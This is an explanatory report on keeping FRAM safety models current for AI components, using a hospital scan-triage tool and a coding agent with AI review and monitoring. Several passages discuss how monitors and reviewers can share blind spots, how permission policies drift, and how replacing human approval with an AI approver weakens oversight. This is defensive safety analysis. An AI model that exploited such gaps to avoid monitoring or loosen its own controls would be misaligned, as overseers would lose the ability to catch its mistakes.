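| Why a scan got its label | A programmer can trace it in the code | Usually nobody can say | She can give a reason, which may be wrong |
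| Time to label 400 scans | Seconds | Minutes or hours | About 13 hours at two minutes each |
| Effect of the test itself | None | None | She gets tired, remembers cases and knows that someone is checking |
| What the result covers | Every scan that the rule treats alike | That version and that mix of scans | That person under test conditions |

The AI software is clearly harder to analyse than the simple program. If the program handles one emergency request correctly, an analyst can tell from the code that it will handle the next in the same way, and can reasonably leave it in the background. One correct label from the AI software is very little evidence that it will label the next scan correctly. But the simple program can't detect a bleed, so the hospital may accept the extra uncertainty for the sake of faster treatment.

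The comparison with the radiographer is closer. She can describe situations that no test includes, such as what she does when the records system fails, and her colleagues can say whether they would do the same. But her ordinary variation is much harder to measure than an AI function's. The driving-simulator researchers had only one ordinary run per driver in each environment for comparison. With an AI function, they could have done hundreds first.

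Repeated runs can also test combinations, which FRAM analysts otherwise have to judge by tracing couplings. Suppose the AI reviewer and the monitoring software in the coding-agent model each miss 10% of security defects. If their mistakes are unrelated, about 1% of defects, or 4 of 400 planted ones, will get past both, but if they share the same blind spots, as many as 40 could. The company could find out which is true by giving both systems the same 400 defects and counting how many both miss. Interviews would not reveal this, because nobody can inspect the blind spots.

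Checking a component's output may take much more work than producing it. The hospital already knows which old scans showed a bleed. Planted defects also come with known answers, but they reveal only the kinds of mistake that somebody thought to plant. To find the agent's other mistakes, an expert has to read its code, which would take 100 hours for 400 changes at 15 minutes each. The expert would also have to sort very different faults into FRAM's three levels of precision, where a confusing comment and a security hole could both count as imprecise. For a component with such varied output, the company would do better to record the kinds of fault separately and follow each through the model.

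## AI components that change faster than the model

A test on 400 old scans measures the version of the sorting software that the hospital was using that day. Later the supplier may replace that version, the hospital may give the software more to do, and the radiologists may change how they work with it. Any of these changes can make a previously correct FRAM model wrong.

### What each kind of change makes out of date

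| Change | Hospital example | What goes out of date |
|---|---|---|
| A new version of the AI | An update finds more small bleeds but does worse when the patient moved | The description of how one function's output varies |
| New instructions or permissions | The hospital lets the software file scans it considers normal | The controls on the function, and sometimes its outputs and couplings |
| People adapt their work | Radiologists stop glancing at scans marked routine | The variability of human functions, and couplings that depended on somebody's habit |

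A new version usually comes with a name and a date, so the hospital at least knows when to look again. But the update can change more than the model's output. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list five ways that code written for the language model Claude Sonnet 5 can break on its successor, Sonnet 5.5. For example, programmers can no longer force the newer version to use a tool. An analyst whose FRAM model included a compulsory database search would have to check whether that coupling still worked.

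Suppliers can change permissions too. On 7 October 2026 Anthropic limited which web pages agents on one of its services could open. An agent can now open an address only if it has already appeared in certain parts of the session, such as a user's message or a search result. An address found only in an attached document doesn't count. Anthropic wanted to reduce the risk of agents leaking data, but a company whose agent followed links in documents would have lost a coupling at once.

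People adapt to new software without announcing it, and their adaptation can cancel out an improvement in the software. Suppose the old version marks 5% of bleeds as routine, and radiologists catch 80% of these by glancing through the routine list, so 1% of all bleeds go unnoticed. The new version marks only 2% as routine, but the radiologists trust it more and catch only 40% of its mistakes, so 1.2% of bleeds go unnoticed. A test of the software alone would have shown a clear improvement. Carlucci and colleagues list a similar hazard, in which a supervisor grows overconfident because a system has performed well and stops examining its output.

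### A background function that drifts

In the coding-agent model, the policies function has seven outputs, including the agent's standing instructions, its permissions, the review requirements and the alert thresholds. Carlucci and colleagues reasonably treat these as stable during a single coding task, but in their first pattern the same policies loosen over weeks and months.

The two positions are compatible because they concern different periods. Suppose the company changes each of the seven outputs on 1% of working days, independently of the others. The chance that all seven stay the same is 93% over one day but below 2% over 60 working days, or about three months. An analyst can therefore stop at the policies when studying how a defect gets through review this afternoon, but not when studying how the company might lose control of its code by next summer.

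Staff could easily miss the drift. Carlucci and colleagues found that public documents from AI developers describe the controls that enforce permissions but not who writes and maintains the policies behind them. Code reviewers judge one change at a time, so they don't assess the combined effect of, say, fifty exceptions granted since January.

To study the drift, an analyst has to move the policies function into the foreground. *A FRAM Glossary* requires at least one input for a foreground function, so the analyst has to identify what prompts people to change a policy. This company has at least four likely prompts: developers ask for exceptions, monitoring staff report rules that never catch anything, a new version of the AI arrives, and managers set delivery targets. Developers and monitoring staff are already in the model, so their influence adds two feedback loops. New versions and delivery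 targets each need a new function to supply them. The model would grow from six functions to eight, and the number of possible couplings from 150 to 280.

That is still a small model, so its size doesn't justify leaving the policies in the background. The harder problem is that the new functions have their own timescales. Delivery targets may stay fixed for three months but change over a year, so the analyst has to decide again where to stop.

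An instantiation can represent a particular period, so the analyst could save work by leaving the policies in the background and drawing two instantiations, one with January's permissions and review requirements and one with July's. Comparing them might show that a defect caught in January would have got through in July. The comparison wouldn't explain why the policies had loosened, which the company would need to know to stop them loosening further.

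### Two months of analysis, 60 days between releases

In the neurosurgery study, collecting the data alone took about two months. Anthropic's *Release notes* give the launch dates of the company's Opus line, whose versions came out about as far apart:

| Version | Launch | Days since the previous version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 73 |
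| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April 2026 | 70 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May 2026 | 42 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July 2026 | 57 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 22 September 2026 | 60 |

The average interval is 60 days. OpenAI's *Changelog* shows a similar pace, with seven flagship models released an average of 65 days apart, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. So an analyst who began a study like the neurosurgery one on the day a flagship model came out would typically finish collecting data at about the time the next one did.

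The analysis could still be current, because customers don't have to switch at once. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the company gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It plans to retire Opus 4.5 on 22 January 2027, almost 14 months after launch, and has said it won't retire Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027. A company that adopted a version at launch, spent two months on the analysis and kept the version for a year would have a current description for ten months.

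The comparison also depends on the product and study chosen. Anthropic's small model, Haiku 4.5, had no successor for 357 days. The neurosurgery FRAM model had 64 functions, and a team could describe a six-function model much faster. The release dates of language models also don't show how often a radiology supplier updates its software, or whether a new version behaves differently on the task that matters to the hospital.

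Counting releases misses changes made under the same name. On 25 September 2026 OpenAI fixed a fault that had impaired image understanding in two models released three days earlier, and advised customers who used images to rerun their evaluations. In February it had updated GPT-5.2 Instant to make its responses "more measured and grounded in tone". The same month it made GPT-5.2 about 40% faster for programmers without altering the model. Speed matters to a FRAM analyst as well as accuracy, because timing is one of the two aspects in the method's simple description of variability. Carlucci and colleagues suggest that very fast output can make developers and reviewers less inclined to check it.

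A version can also disappear at short notice. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, suspended access on 12 June and restored it on 1 July. Any company that had already switched to it needed another version for those 19 days, regardless of the assumptions in its FRAM model.

It may be better to compare the length of a study with the notice period than with the interval between releases. A company that started a two-month study when it received a retirement notice would finish at about the time requests to the old version began to fail. But it could start earlier, because the recommended replacement for Opus 4.5 had been available for two months when Anthropic gave notice. It also might not need to repeat the whole study.

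### Updating only the affected part

Because Hollnagel leaves open how a function is carried out, the function "sort the scans by urgency" stays in the hospital model when the supplier replaces the software. It still receives images from "take the scan" and passes a label to "read the scan". The analyst might need to recheck only how the label varies and how that variation affects downstream functions.

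The hospital could do this in four stages:

1. Run both versions on the same 400 scans that showed a bleed, and compare the labels scan by scan.
2. Run both on a normal day's scans, most of which show no bleed, and count how many each version marks as urgent.
3. Revise the description of the label's variability, then ask the radiologists how the new labels would affect their reading.
4. If the reports would reach the ward as promptly and accurately as before, stop. If not, continue to "treat the patient".

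Suppose the old version missed 20 of the 400 bleeds and the new one misses 8. The new version catches 16 of the original 20 but misses 4 that the old version caught. If the two versions were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time, so the improvement is probably real. The 4 new misses also matter, because radiologists who had learned to watch for the old version's mistakes would not expect them.

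The second stage guards against an improvement that comes from marking more scans as urgent. If the department takes 200 scans a day and the urgent share rises from 10% to 20%, the urgent list doubles from 20 scans to 40. The night reader opens only urgent scans, so night work could double too. Reports might then arrive later, even though every function and coupling in the model would be unchanged.

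There is a strong case for revising only part of the model after a routine update like this one. At the neurosurgery study's rate of five hours per function, redoing "sort the scans" and "read the scan" would take 10 hours, compared with 25 for the whole hospital model. In a 64-function model whose AI component was equally isolated, it would take 10 hours instead of 320.

### When the shortcut fails

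The saving disappears if the AI component affects nearly every function. Here, the coding agent sends its code to the developer, who sends it on for review, and its activity logs to the monitoring function. So all four foreground functions are either the agent's own work or downstream of it, and an analyst who followed every link after an update would have to redo the whole foreground.

Even that would miss the alert thresholds. They come from the policies function, which has no inputs, so no path leads to it from the agent. But the thresholds may suit only the old version of the agent. Carlucci and colleagues would require the company to detect such a mismatch, then either strengthen the safeguards or restrict the AI to what the existing ones can handle. An analyst revising part of a model should therefore also check upstream for any control that somebody set for the old version.

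New abilities can change the structure of the model. In October 2026 OpenAI gave developers using its agent service the option to let an agent schedule its own follow-up work. In the coding-agent model, a developer's instructions start each task. If the company turned on scheduling, the agent's own output could start the next task. The analyst would then need to add that coupling and ask who notices when the work continues unattended.

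New users can have the same effect without any change to the software. If ward doctors begin to see the urgency labels, some may take "routine" to mean that the patient is safe. A label that was good enough for ordering a list would then also influence treatment. Rerunning the 400 scans would not detect this, because the labels would be the same.

Removing a human step is the riskiest of these changes, since that step may have been compensating for the AI's mistakes. Since 30 October 2026, OpenAI has let eligible customers use an AI model to approve or deny some of an agent's requests to use tools or gain permissions. In the FRAM model of the coding agent, the developer gives those approvals. If an AI model gave them instead, the coupling would look the same, because an approval would still control the agent, but the approving model might miss the same problems the agent does. In the hospital,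 if radiologists stopped glancing through the routine list, there would be one fewer chance to catch a wrong label, and there are already few.

The driving-simulator study is another reason for caution, because its model did not predict reliably under changed conditions without adaptation. An analyst can reasonably assume that many functions will still apply after an update, but should test whether the predictions still hold.

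### How this differs from replacing a pump

Engineers have long used change control for ordinary equipment. Somebody proposes a change, others assess its effects and approve it, and staff test the equipment before putting it back into service. A like-for-like replacement, such as a new pump built to the old pump's specification, usually needs much less scrutiny.

An AI update can look like a like-for-like replacement when it isn't one. Both versions of the sorting software accept the same images and produce the same labels, but no specification lists which bleeds each will find, so the hospital has to test them to find out how similar they are. Anthropic likewise advises customers to test a replacement thoroughly on their own tasks well before the old version's retirement date.

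The owner of a pump also decides when to replace it. A hospital could keep an old scanner running for years, but a company that uses an AI model hosted by its supplier can keep the model only until the supplier retires it. Anthropic's *Adapt to new model personas after deprecations* gives about a year as the usual time from release to deprecation, when Anthropic stops recommending a model and sets its retirement date.

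Customers have some control before then. Since July 2026, administrators at Anthropic's large business customers have been able to choose which models their staff can use, so they could hold back a new version until someone had tested it. When OpenAI pointed several model names at newer versions in January 2026, it kept some older versions available under dated names. An analyst should record the exact dated version in the FRAM model's description of the function, because a general name may refer to a different version a month later.

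Change control is least useful against gradual adaptation, because it begins with a proposal and nobody formally proposes changes such as radiologists glancing at fewer scans.

### Keeping a FRAM model current

FRAM users recognise the need for updating. In a conference talk on using FRAM for software systems, Tanner Lund of the jobs website Indeed points out that such systems change constantly, so people regularly need to update their understanding of how things work. *A dynamic version of the FRAM for capturing variability in complex operations* (2021) is one attempt to improve existing FRAM software, which it criticises for being unable to capture how variability changes over time. Even a tool that could capture this would depend on somebody noticing that a function or coupling had changed.

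Good examples of regularly updated models are hard to find. Sujan and colleagues write that changes to Scottish dentistry after the pandemic probably call for further modelling of fluoride varnishing. The existing model may therefore have gone out of date for reasons unrelated to AI.

A team could keep a model current with less effort by attaching a measurement to each important assumption and revising the model when the measurement changes. For example, the neurosurgery team's head nurse recorded how long staff spent together. For the coding agent, Carlucci and colleagues also suggest tracking how much of the agent's activity is monitored and checking the quality of a sample of reviews. They would publish summary figures and give only an auditor the sensitive details that an attacker could exploit. These measurements could reveal the drift that a model of a single task leaves out, but nobody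 has yet tested whether they give enough warning.

The hospital would notice some changes much sooner than others. A jump from 20 urgent labels a day to 40 would be obvious almost immediately. Wrong labels on bleeds are rarer. With 20 bleeds a week and an error rate of 5%, the hospital should expect about four wrong labels in four weeks. An update that doubled the error rate would raise that to about eight, but unchanged software would also produce eight or more in about one four-week period in 20. The hospital might therefore need several months to be confident that the software had got worse.

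The hospital could detect a change much faster by running a fixed set of saved scans every week. If the software always gives the same label to the same scan, a single different label would show that something had changed, even if the supplier had announced nothing. A language model whose answers vary would need repeated runs and a comparison of averages. To detect changes in how radiologists use the labels, which the saved scans would not reveal, the hospital could count how often they open a routine scan out of turn, and send someone to watch a few shifts if the number fell.
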